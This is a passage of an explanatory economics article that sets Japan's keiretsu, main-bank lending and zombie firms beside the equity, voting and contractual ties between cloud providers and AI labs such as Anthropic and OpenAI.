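Industrial companies kept more of their shareholdings than banks did. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, reports that companies owned just over 20% of Japan's listed shares throughout the first two decades of this century. Cross-shareholdings fell, but one-way stakes replaced them, so ownership by companies is a poor measure of how much of the old system survives.

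The figure has since fallen to 17.7%, a record low, according to the *2025 Shareownership Survey* by JPX, the group that runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It was 18.7% a year earlier. The holdings rose in value by 21%, to about ¥215 trillion, but the holdings of all investors together rose by 28%.

Regulators have been pushing companies to sell their cross-shareholdings. Since 2015 Japan's Corporate Governance Code has required companies to disclose why they keep them, as RIETI's *Governance Challenge for Japanese Companies* notes. In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked listed companies to pay more attention to their cost of capital, the return investors expect on their money. Shares held only to please a business partner are hard to justify by that standard.

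Companies must also now list their 60 largest strategic shareholdings. Japan's Financial Services Agency has warned that some may be avoiding the rule by relabelling these shares as ordinary investments, according to Global Finance's *Japan Megabanks’ Sale Of Strategic Shares Marks Big Priority Shift*. Nomura (2024) reports that the agency wants companies that relabel shares to explain their reasons, how they will vote the shares and when they expect to sell them. In July 2026 the head of Japanese mergers at Nomura, an investment bank that earns fees from such sales, called the unwinding "a major driver of deal activity".

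The clubs have lasted better than the shareholdings. Rudlin Consulting's *People rather than shareholding unite Japan’s conglomerates* reports that the heads of Mitsubishi's member companies still meet for lunch through the Friday Club.

### Five marks of a keiretsu

The membership lists were wrong partly because they treated a single tie, such as a shared lender, as proof of a group. Checking several ties separately is safer. The five ties below fit horizontal groups best. In a vertical group, the manufacturer takes the bank's place and most of the ownership runs one way. Even in horizontal groups, trade ties were weak, so a set of companies can resemble a keiretsu without being strong on all five.

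1. Members own shares in one another. An investor's stake in a company that owns none of the investor's shares does not count.
2. There are many members, and control of each company depends on several of them voting together.
3. A bank or other financier coordinates the members, as Sumitomo Bank did when it told others to keep their Mazda shares. Supplying money to all of them is not enough.
4. Members favour one another in business beyond what price and quality would explain. Heavy trade alone proves little, because the seller may simply have the best product.
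5. Members rescue one another at a cost to themselves. The evidence is stronger when companies with no loans to recover also help.

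## What group membership did to Japanese firms

When a group rescues a member, the other members may bear the cost, so economists have studied whether those members earned less. They have also studied whether membership made profits steadier and helped weak companies recover faster. Most studies compare companies in the six horizontal groups with independent ones. They generally find that group companies earned less, but economists disagree about why.

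### Lower profits with a narrower spread

In 1976 the economists Richard Caves and Masu Uekusa studied whether the horizontal groups acted as cartels. According to Lincoln and Shimotani, Caves and Uekusa suggested that members charged one another efficient prices and used their combined market power against outsiders. If so, members should have earned more than independent companies. Caves and Uekusa found that members earned less, and the economist Iwao Nakatani found the same in 1984.

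Nakatani suggested that the groups worked as insurance. Members gave up some profit as a premium, and in return the group would bail them out if they got into trouble. This could explain why members' profits were lower and varied less.

From 1977 to 1982, the average profit rate among manufacturers on Nakatani's list was 16.7% for 191 group companies and 24.1% for 55 independent ones, according to Hayashi (1997) in *The Main Bank System and Corporate Investment*. The profit rate is after-tax earnings plus depreciation, divided by the value of a company's buildings and equipment. Group companies' profit rates varied less, with a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points, compared with 21.5 for the independents.

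The narrower spread is weaker evidence of insurance than it looks, because it combines differences among companies with changes from year to year and so does not show how steady any one company's profits were. Group companies also had lower average profits. Relative to the average, the standard deviation was 78% for group companies and 89% for independents, a much smaller gap than between the standard deviations themselves. Okamuro notes in *Risk Sharing in the Supplier Relationship* that a later study by the economist Odagiri (1992) did not support Nakatani's idea of mutual insurance.

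The lower average could also simply reflect which companies count as members, because very profitable companies had less need to borrow, as Miwa and Ramseyer pointed out.

### Insurance between two firms

Suppose two companies each earn ¥20 billion in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, and one company's luck does not affect the other's. Each company's profit then averages ¥10 billion, with a standard deviation of ¥10 billion.

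The companies now agree that whichever earns more will pay half of the difference to the other. If both have a good year, each keeps ¥20 billion. If only one does, each ends up with ¥10 billion. The average is still ¥10 billion, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls by half, and the standard deviation falls to ¥7.1 billion.

The agreement also weakens each company's incentive to do better. If one company's managers find a way to earn an extra ¥1 billion, the company keeps only ¥500 million. *Risk Absorption in Japanese Subcontracting* (Asanuma and Kikutani, 1991) uses a model in which a company's effort is proportional to the share of the gains it keeps. If a company that keeps everything would work hard enough to add ¥2 billion a year to its profit, one that keeps half would add only ¥1 billion.

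| Part of the difference paid over | Share of extra profit kept | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | ¥12.0 billion | ¥10.0 billion |
| A quarter | 75% | ¥11.5 billion | ¥7.9 billion |
| Half | 50% | ¥11.0 billion | ¥7.1 billion |

Moving from no sharing to a quarter removes most of the risk that sharing can remove. Moving from a quarter to a half removes much less risk but costs just as much profit, so two sensible companies would probably stop short of sharing equally. Their shareholders may not want the agreement, since an investor can spread the risk by owning shares in both companies. Managers, employees and lenders have more to gain from it.

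Payments between members cannot by themselves lower a group's average profit, because the money stays within the group. If membership did lower members' profits, either they made less effort or someone else, such as the bank, was keeping part of the premium.

### Monitoring and investment

A lender who knows little about a company may refuse to finance a good factory, because a badly run company would describe its plans just as favourably. The company then has to wait until it has enough cash of its own. A main bank knows its client better, so it should recognise a good project and lend for it even when the client is short of cash. If main banks can do this, investment by companies with close bank ties should depend less on how much cash they have.

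In *Corporate Structure, Liquidity, and Investment* (1991), Hoshi, Kashyap and Scharfstein found that investment followed cash flow much more closely at independent companies than at group companies. They compared 121 group companies with 24 independents from Nakatani's list between 1977 and 1982. Because a company with good prospects may have both high investment and plenty of cash, they controlled for Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A high q suggests that investors expect new investment to be profitable. In *Bank Monitoring and Investment* (1991), the same economists tracked companies that had shifted from bank loans towards bonds, and found that a shortage of cash limited their investment more than before.

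Hayashi repeated the first comparison with better data on companies' assets. The new data separated equipment purchases from equipment sales and covered five types of asset, while the original data required an indirect estimate. For the 490 companies in both sets, the standard deviation of q was 4.4 in the original data and 1.1 in Hayashi's, which suggests that the original data measured capital badly.

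The table shows Hayashi's estimates of how much more a company invested when its cash flow was ¥100 above its own average for the period. Hayashi did not have the original data, so the first row uses a close substitute.

| Data and comparison | Group companies, or companies with a main bank | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute for the original data, Nakatani's list | ¥6 | ¥62 |
| Better data, Nakatani's list | ¥21 | ¥38 |
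| Better data, without three of the independents | ¥21 | ¥19 |
| Better data, sorted by largest lender | ¥29 | ¥29 |

The three companies had a few years of exceptionally high investment when they had little cash, which suggests that a lack of cash was not holding them back. Judging by their loans, all three even had a main bank. Yet these few years account for most of the apparent disadvantage of being independent. Hayashi also tried a simpler method that does not compare each company with its own average, and found the opposite result, that cash mattered more at group companies.

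Hayashi concluded that having a main bank did not change how much a firm's investment depended on cash. A sample of about 50 independent firms could miss a modest effect, but the comparison by largest lender covers 678 companies and shows no difference either. The claim that main banks freed their clients to invest therefore has little support from this period.

Monitoring could also help by removing bad managers. In 1982 the retired head of Mitsui Bank, who sat on the board of the department store Mitsukoshi, led the effort that ousted its president during a scandal. Lincoln and Shimotani cite several studies in which banks sent executives to the boards of struggling clients, whose profits and growth then improved. Some of those companies would probably have recovered anyway, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one.

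### What main banks charged

A main bank that knows a client well also has power over it. If the client asks another bank for a loan, that bank may wonder why the main bank didn't lend the money, and may refuse or charge more. The main bank can then raise its own rates without losing the client. Economists call the resulting extra profit a rent.

Weinstein and Yafeh (1998), in *On the costs of a bank-centered financial system*, found that when access to capital markets was limited, companies with close bank ties got more capital than other companies but did not earn more or grow faster. They also paid more for their capital. Weinstein and Yafeh concluded that the banks kept most of the benefit, which would explain why group companies had low profits even if their managers worked as hard as anyone else's.

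Weinstein and Yafeh also took the clients' slow growth as a sign that banks discouraged risky but profitable projects. A lender has good reason to discourage them. Suppose a project costs ¥10 billion and has an even chance of returning ¥30 billion or nothing, for an average profit of ¥5 billion. A bank that lends the whole cost at 5% interest earns ¥0.5 billion if the project succeeds and loses ¥10 billion if it fails. If the bank also owns 5% of the company, the legal limit for most of the later years of this period, it earns only about ¥1 billion more if the project succeeds.

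Companies that depended on a bank may have been riskier borrowers whom a competitive lender would also have charged more, so their high cost of capital does not prove that banks were exploiting them. *Understanding the rise and decline of the Japanese main bank system* offers a different account of how bank control could reduce profits, with a model in which banks with plenty of money to lend push their clients to invest too much. The model also predicts that companies freed by financial deregulation would prefer to issue shares for their promising projects and leave the banks with more of the risk of failure.

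### Help for weak members at the expense of strong ones

The two companies in the earlier example had equal prospects, so neither expected to pay more than it received. If one instead averaged ¥15 billion a year and the other ¥5 billion, paying half the difference would cost the stronger company an average of ¥5 billion a year. Its shareholders would be better off if it left the agreement.

*Keiretsu Networks and Corporate Performance in Japan* (Lincoln, Gerlach and Ahmadjian, 1996) examined 197 large companies over 24 years and found that group companies earned less on average. Weak companies recovered faster if they had group ties, but strong companies with group ties later fell behind strong independent ones. Profits therefore varied much less among group companies.

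This is better evidence of insurance than Hayashi's spread of profit rates, because it follows companies over time. Profits at any company tend to move back towards the average, but they did so faster inside the groups. Lincoln and colleagues could not observe most of the payments, so they still had to infer the help from later profits. A cheap loan, a generous price or a new manager could each produce the same recovery.

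A seat in a presidents' club was almost enough on its own to predict this redistribution. Other ties to the group mattered a great deal for companies without a seat but, with one exception, added almost nothing for companies that had one. Lincoln and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that a group was just a main bank and its clients. It also poses a problem for Miwa and Ramseyer's view that researchers could learn little from the clubs' lunches about how companies behaved.

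Lincoln and Shimotani think the cost of group membership is better described as a tax than as an insurance premium. The groups took the most from their healthiest members, whereas an insurer charges the most to the customers most likely to make a claim. A strong company's managers might still have accepted this, because the group's shareholdings protected their jobs too.

Banks also rescued clients outside their own groups. Lincoln and Shimotani report Morck and Nakamura's finding that a main bank waited for clearer signs of distress before helping such a client, and then restructured it more thoroughly. These clients returned to normal faster once the bank stepped in. Group members seem to have received help earlier and with fewer demands, which was easier for their managers but may have left the causes of the trouble in place.

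### Lending to failing companies in the 1990s

By the early 1990s the banks needed help themselves. Share prices lost about 60% of their value within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many borrowers could no longer repay, and the land securing their loans was worth less than they owed.

Banks had a strong reason not to admit this. Suppose a bank has lent ¥10 billion to a company that cannot pay ¥300 million of interest. If the bank classifies the loan as at risk, it usually has to set aside ¥7 billion against losses, which reduces its capital. If it instead lends the company another ¥300 million to pay the interest, a practice economists call evergreening, it can report the original loan as healthy.

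*Unnatural Selection* (Peek and Rosengren, 2003) analyzed 96,565 records, each covering one bank's lending to one listed company in one year between 1993 and 1999. Banks were more likely to increase a loan when the borrower had a lower return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the company owns) or less cash readily available.

Peek and Rosengren then extended the sample to other lenders. The table gives their estimates as odds, meaning the chance that a lender increased its loan divided by the chance that it did not. The table compares two otherwise similar companies whose returns on assets differ by five percentage points.

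| Lender | Extra odds of a larger loan for the weaker company |
|---|---|
| Main bank, same group | 57% |
| Main bank, different group or none | 62% |
| Other bank, same group | 45% |
| Other bank, different group or none | 36% |
| Insurer or other nonbank lender, same group | 37% |
| Insurer or other nonbank lender, different group or none | 8% (could be chance) |
| Government-controlled bank | 25% |

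Sharing a group with the borrower made almost no difference to main banks' lending to weak companies, but it made a large difference to lending by insurers and other nonbank lenders. Weak companies may simply have asked for more loans, but then insurers outside their groups should have increased their lending more than they did, unless the companies did not ask them.

Main banks that lent more to struggling clients do not seem to have done so because they knew the clients were about to recover. Between 1996 and 1998, shares in companies whose main bank had increased its loans to them did 3% to 3.5% worse over the following year than shares in comparable companies.

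Economists disagree about how much the banks' own weakness mattered. *Unnatural Selection* (2005), the published version of the study, says evergreening was more common at banks close to their minimum capital. In *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005)*, Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016) recalculated what the estimates implied. They agreed that credit had moved from viable companies to unviable ones, but found that this happened regardless of a bank's capital level.

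Government pressure may be part of the reason. Shinsei Bank, which judged borrowers more strictly than its rivals, faced demands to keep lending to troubled companies. The head of Japan's financial regulator said the bank "should behave in line with other Japanese banks".

Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, studied what this lending did to healthy competitors. They called a company a zombie if it paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would have paid on the same debts. By this measure, about 30% of listed non-financial companies were zombies in the early 2000s, though they owned only about 15% of the assets. The measure does not use profits, so zombies are not unprofitable by definition. But it misses cases where a bank makes a new loan at a normal rate so the borrower can repay an old one, a common form of evergreening.

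Zombies harm competitors by keeping workers and customers that would otherwise move to better companies. This keeps wages higher and prices lower, so healthy companies have less reason to expand. Using data on roughly 1,800 to 2,500 listed companies a year from 1981 to 2002, Caballero and colleagues found that healthy companies invested less and hired more slowly in industries with more zombies. They estimated that a typical healthy wholesaler missed out on investment worth 43% of its capital between 1993 and 2002, or more than three and a half years' worth. Their more cautious estimate was 17%.

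A declining industry might have both more zombies and less investment without either causing the other. Caballero and colleagues therefore compared healthy companies with zombies in the same industry and year. The effect on investment remained, but the effect on hiring weakened and could have been due to chance once they also controlled for sales growth. Their study does not separate group members from other companies, so it measures the damage from subsidised lending in general.

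### Manufacturers and their suppliers

Economists once thought that Japanese manufacturers used suppliers as a cushion, ordering more parts in good times and cancelling contracts in bad ones. Asanuma and Kikutani argued that manufacturers protected their regular suppliers instead. In their model, the price a carmaker pays is

p = b + α(c − b)

where b is the target price, c is the supplier's actual cost and α is the share of any overrun that the carmaker covers. If the target is ¥100, the cost turns out to be ¥110 and α is 0.9, the carmaker pays ¥109 and the supplier bears ¥1 of the overrun.

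Asanuma and Kikutani estimated α for 75 to 97 suppliers each of Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Mitsubishi, using data from 1977 to 1987. They divided the standard deviation of a supplier's profit by the standard deviation of its costs and subtracted the result from one. The average was about 0.9 for all four carmakers. It was higher for small suppliers and for those that sold at least a third of their output to one carmaker, the suppliers least able to absorb a shock alone.

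Okamuro showed that this method can indicate insurance where none exists. Suppose a supplier's costs are always 95% of its sales. If its sales double from ¥100 million to ¥200 million, its costs rise by ¥95 million and its profit by ¥5 million. The formula gives an α of about 0.95, although the carmaker has not covered anything. When Okamuro applied the same formula to the carmakers' own sales and profits, it implied that they passed more than 90% of the risk of falling demand to their suppliers or dealers. Carmakers could have absorbed the risk of rising costs while passing on the risk of falling demand, but the formula is poor evidence for either because it gives a high figure whenever profits are much smaller than costs or sales.

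Okamuro instead measured how much the profit rates of 74 suppliers varied between 1985 and 1997. Profits varied more as the main customer's share of a supplier's sales rose to about half, and less as it rose further. Carmakers seemed to absorb a small part of the risk for suppliers that depended heavily on them. This held for Toyota's suppliers but not for Nissan's. The sample consists mostly of large suppliers, and the unlisted ones chose to publish their accounts, so it probably leaves out some that did badly.

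Lincoln and Shimotani describe a study that seems to contradict this. It found that the Nissan group helped its weak members and the Toyota group did not. But that study measured how sharply profits rebounded after a bad spell, while Okamuro measured how steady they were. Toyota was known for stepping in before a supplier's problems grew, which would keep profits steady and leave little to rebound from. Nissan was known for noticing problems late and then bailing the supplier out.

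Toyota could also be generous to suppliers. In 2002 the Nagoya tax office ruled that the very high prices it had paid to Toyota Boshoku, a struggling supplier, were subsidies, and billed Toyota for undeclared income. The case is rare direct evidence of a kind of payment that researchers usually have to infer.

This protection had drawbacks for some suppliers. *The effect of Keiretsu affiliation and resource dependencies on supplier firm performance* (2006) covers all 470 of Japan's first-tier car-parts suppliers, which sell directly to carmakers. Suppliers did better when they depended less on the carmaker and when the carmaker depended more on them.

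### Lists, decades and depositors

The most dependable of these results is that members of horizontal groups earned less. It holds whether membership is defined by Nakatani's list or by the several kinds of tie that Lincoln and colleagues measured. Hayashi finds a similar pattern when ignoring groups and sorting companies by their largest lender, with profit rates of 16.6% for those with a main bank and 23.9% for those without. Nobody has fully separated the effect of joining a group from the reasons less profitable companies might join one.

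Other results depend more on the list. By the largest-lender test, 31 of Nakatani's 55 independents had a main bank, while 28 of the 191 group companies had none. Comparing the two sets is therefore a poor test of what main banks do. It also leaves out most companies, since Nakatani's study could not classify 420 of Hayashi's 687 manufacturers.

The redistribution documented by Lincoln and colleagues weakened in the late 1980s and, according to Lincoln and Shimotani, weakened further in the 1990s, just as lending to failing companies became widespread. These opposite trends would be odd if both were forms of group insurance. But banks, unlike healthy manufacturers, often had to report a large loss if they stopped helping a weak partner. Peek and Rosengren likewise blamed the banks' incentives more than the groups.

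Opinions of the groups changed over the same years. In a 1984 passage quoted by Lincoln and Gerlach in *Intervention and Redistribution* (2010), Nakatani wrote that the groups might help explain how well Japan's economy adjusted to new conditions. By the late 1990s, according to Lincoln and Shimotani, the stock market was rewarding banks and companies that refused to bail out their affiliates.

The findings on evergreening and zombies depend on how banks get their money. Banks lend mostly their depositors' money, and the Japanese government guaranteed those deposits. Depositors had little reason to withdraw when loans went bad, so the banks could keep lending while the likely cost to the government grew. Minimum capital rules gave the banks a further reason to hide losses. Amazon and Google have no insured depositors and no required capital ratio. They might still put off admitting that an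 investment in a lab had failed, but their own shareholders would bear the loss.

The other mechanisms can work without a bank. Two manufacturers can insure each other, and a carmaker can support a supplier by paying it more. Any supplier of money or equipment can overcharge a customer that has no alternative. For an AI lab that relies on one cloud provider, Weinstein and Yafeh's finding may therefore be more relevant than the better-known story of zombie firms.

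## Equity, votes and influence in the AI partnerships

Japanese banks could influence clients while owning no more than 5% of their shares, because the clients needed their loans. Amazon and Google own much more of Anthropic than that, but their shares carry no votes. A cloud provider's influence over a lab can depend on its contractual rights as well as its economic stake and votes. An investor may have the right to block certain decisions or advise on them, to be the lab's only supplier, to use its technology, or to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

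### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October draft of its prospectus, describes five classes of shares, only two of which carry a claim on the company's value.

| Class | Holders | Claim on value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
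| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Limited matters only |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The general vote fills three, so the founders' single Class F share is enough to decide those three. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four, though one of those appointments needs further approval, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust has places for five trustees and had one vacancy at the time of the IPO. The trustees choose new trustees after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and they serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals.

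Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If enough founders leave, he expects the trust to run the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees who join a competitor lose their voting shares. A rival therefore cannot gain votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

### Amazon's notes and the 12% limit

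In its final prospectus of November 2026, Anthropic put Amazon's stake after the IPO at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Anthropic also announced that the banks managing the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. This reduced the two stakes to about 14.5% and 13.3%.

Amazon's claim on Anthropic's value is larger than its shareholding because it also owns convertible notes. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) works through the figures in the prospectus. The notes have a face value of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. At the IPO price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8 billion. Amazon received 293 million of them at the IPO and kept notes for the other 1.55 billion. With all 1.84 billion shares, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic.

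The notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%, yet Amazon owns 14.6%. The two percentages probably use different totals. The 14.6% is a share of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the IPO. On that count, Amazon's shares from sources other than the notes already exceeded 12%, so no notes could have converted. But Anthropic may have to issue more shares later, for example to employees with stock options. Cape Fear Advisors counts 18.1 billion shares when it includes all of these. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of 16.1 billion, so the total used for the limit probably includes some of the future shares but not all.

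The limit applies to how much Amazon can hold at one time, not to how much it can receive over the years. Suppose an investor owns 12 of a company's 100 shares and has notes for ten more. If the company issues 50 shares to other people, the investor can convert notes for six shares and own 18 out of 156, or 11.5%. It can also make room by selling two of its original 12 shares, then convert notes for two more. Amazon's remaining notes convert at the end of each quarter if there is room, and Anthropic repays in cash any that are left at maturity.

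Amazon chose not to waive the limit for the IPO. If Amazon can waive it alone, the limit does little to protect Anthropic from a larger Amazon stake. It may help Amazon more, for instance in dealing with competition regulators. Amazon also loses little by waiting to convert its notes, because they gain value along with the shares and Class N shares would bring it no votes.

### Influence through Anthropic's contracts

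A supplier without votes can still attach conditions to its money. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, Rijo reports, and some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Google bought $10 billion of shares at the IPO, which halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request under their agreement. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares in stages, as it delivers chips and Anthropic puts them to use. Broadcom, another chip supplier, lends Anthropic the rent on its equipment at 9% interest, which rises to 13% during a contractual "Breach Period".

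Terms like these reward Anthropic for earning more revenue and for using particular chips, without any supplier casting a vote. Zinner cautions that the terms do not show that a supplier has put pressure on Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the terms are, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue and capacity targets in the contracts it published.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its ties with Amazon, Google and Microsoft create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", as Lichtenberg reports. The cloud providers see Anthropic's prices, and they may put other customers' compute needs first or learn things about its operations that help them compete with Claude. Companies have to disclose serious risks before selling shares to the public, and a long list of risks helps protect them from lawsuits. The warning is therefore good evidence that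 the providers could misuse their position, but not that any of them has.

### Microsoft and OpenAI since 2019

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. In 2020 it announced a supercomputer built solely for OpenAI. In its early years the investment gave Microsoft a claim on OpenAI's profits, with a reported cap of $92 billion, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

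Microsoft had little formal power over OpenAI's board. One person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, and Microsoft later had an observer at OpenAI's board meetings. It gave up the observer seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were much stronger. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, the compute and the data.

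Under an "AGI clause", Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most valuable work better than people. The term is vague, and the clause gave the two companies opposing interests in its meaning. OpenAI would have kept more of its revenue if its technology qualified as AGI, so Microsoft would have had a reason to argue that it did not.

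Microsoft has held a 27% stake in OpenAI since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, but it does not control the board, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. In the reorganisation, the two companies also agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) notes that OpenAI still had to offer some of its products for software developers only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

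This exclusivity came under strain in February 2026, when Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would use Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not take legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). That month OpenAI and Microsoft also said that their definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

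Two months later they changed the agreement again. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced these terms on 27 April 2026:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products come to Azure first, unless Microsoft does not support the capabilities they need.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to other companies.
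- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

OpenAI's payments stay at 20% of revenue, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded from the wording about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in force. He quoted both announcements to show that the clause had lasted only two months after the companies said it was unchanged.

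Microsoft thus lost the power to keep OpenAI's products off rival clouds but kept much of the financial benefit. By 30 June 2026 it had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised to invest. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to 30 June. That sum includes OpenAI's payments for Azure as well as the revenue share, and Microsoft has to cover the cost of providing that computing.

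OpenAI has meanwhile sold more shares to other investors. Amazon completed its $50 billion investment and owns roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times story cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. SoftBank owned about 11% at the end of 2025 and has invested more since. At Amazon's price, the $122 billion OpenAI secured in March 2026 would buy about 12% of the company and reduce Microsoft's stake from 27% to about 24%, not counting any shares Microsoft bought in the same round.

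### What the FTC's staff found

The best evidence about contractual rights comes from the FTC study, because the agency's staff could read unpublished company documents. In January 2024 the commission sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It used a legal power that lets it study business practices without investigating a particular offence.

The orders required the companies to provide the partnership agreements and explain the reasons for them. The companies also had to report how the partnerships affected decisions such as product releases, how they expected the deals to affect competition, how they competed for inputs such as chips, and what they had told other governments. They supplied information up to September 2024, and the staff published their study in January 2025.

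The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They also removed or combined many details to protect trade secrets, so they often attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it. They sorted the terms into five groups:

1. Equity and revenue sharing. The cloud providers had large financial claims on the labs, and more than one agreement gave them a share of revenue. Some of the companies had considered whether a provider might eventually buy its partner outright, though others were less keen on the idea.
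2. Consultation, control and exclusivity. At least one provider's executives could advise the lab, and at least one agreement entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. One lab could not release a new model through its own service before it appeared on the provider's cloud. Nor could the lab attract customers by keeping a substantially better model for itself.
3. Cloud spending. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the provider's own services. One provider thought this limited its risk, since it could use the equipment itself or rent it to others if the lab failed.
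4. Resources and information. Labs got compute at discounts, some much larger than certain advertised ones. Providers got access to technology, financial results and customer data, and one could see a lab's revenue trends week by week. At least one partnership let engineers work inside the other company, which one participant called "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge. The partners could also exchange training data and design chips together.
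5. Product expansion. Providers could build the labs' models into their own software, and the labs could reach more customers through the providers' clouds.

The documents also show why a provider might value information more than a vote. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another document called a partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for seeing what infrastructure AI would need. Knowing this early could help a provider plan its data centres and chips, even if the lab's shares became worthless.

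The staff named three areas to watch. The first was access to inputs. A provider might limit the compute it supplied to labs other than its partner, and the partnerships might make it harder for others to hire skilled engineers. The second was the difficulty of switching providers, because of exclusivity, spending commitments and software that works on only one kind of chip. The third was sensitive information, which a provider could use to build products that compete with its partner's. The staff presented all three as possibilities, not as harms they had found.

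Some of these terms have changed a great deal since September 2024. OpenAI no longer has an exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Azure still gets OpenAI's products first, but OpenAI can also sell them elsewhere.

The study put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion, based on news reports and company announcements. By the IPO, Amazon's total had grown to about $18 billion and Google's to about $33 billion, including the shares Google bought that day.

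The study also examined three separate partnerships before any provider had invested in both labs. Amazon and Microsoft now have stakes in both, so each could learn about two competitors. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the staff's concern about information is still relevant, but it does not show whether the data-sharing terms they saw are still in force.

### Why investors accept shares without votes

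Lichtenberg compares the Anthropic stakes to Microsoft's investment in Apple in 1997, when Apple was in serious financial trouble. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting shares and promised to keep making Office for the Mac for five years. Apple made Internet Explorer the default browser on the Mac, and the two companies licensed each other's patents. Microsoft therefore got much of what it wanted by contract and did not need a vote on Apple's directors.

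Amazon and Google similarly earn money from renting compute to Anthropic and reselling Claude. But Apple badly needed help, while Anthropic could choose among several rich investors and its founders wanted to limit any one company's ownership. Microsoft accepted non-voting shares in Apple anyway, so a founder's bargaining power cannot be the only reason investors accept them. Avoiding regulatory scrutiny may be another. Microsoft was under antitrust scrutiny in 1997, and voting shares in a competitor would probably have attracted more.

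Votes would also give an investor little power at Anthropic. Even if every share with a claim on value carried a vote, Amazon's 14.6% would give it only about 7% of the general vote, because the founders' share carries 50.1%. The general vote would decide only three of the seven board seats. The lack of votes need not lower the price when an investor sells, since a Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it.

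The table lists the main stakes. The Anthropic percentages come from the final prospectus and exclude the extra shares the banks bought.

| Investor | Lab | Stake | Votes | Other rights and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all its notes converted | None | Converts more notes when the 12% limit allows; sells compute and resells Claude |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | None | Sets conditions on future funding; sells compute and resells Claude |
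| Nvidia | Anthropic | 0.9% bought at the IPO | None on these shares | Supplies chips |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | 0.1% bought at the IPO, besides earlier investments | None on these shares | Sells compute and resells Claude |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27% in October 2025, probably less now | Does not appoint the board | Licence through 2032; capped revenue share through 2030; new products first on Azure |
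| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 11% at the end of 2025 | Does not appoint the board | Invested again in 2026 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% | Does not appoint the board | Supplies compute, including its own chips |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 3.5% | Does not appoint the board | Supplies chips |

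## Compute commitments and circular investment

Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by the time of the IPO, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Google had invested about $33 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with it by July 2033. If Anthropic returned all of each company's investment as payment for compute, it would cover only 16% of its minimum commitment to Amazon and 27% of its minimum to Google. The rest has to come from customers and other investors. These deals are therefore only partly circular, though the circular part can still distort accounts and spread losses.

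### One investment, step by step

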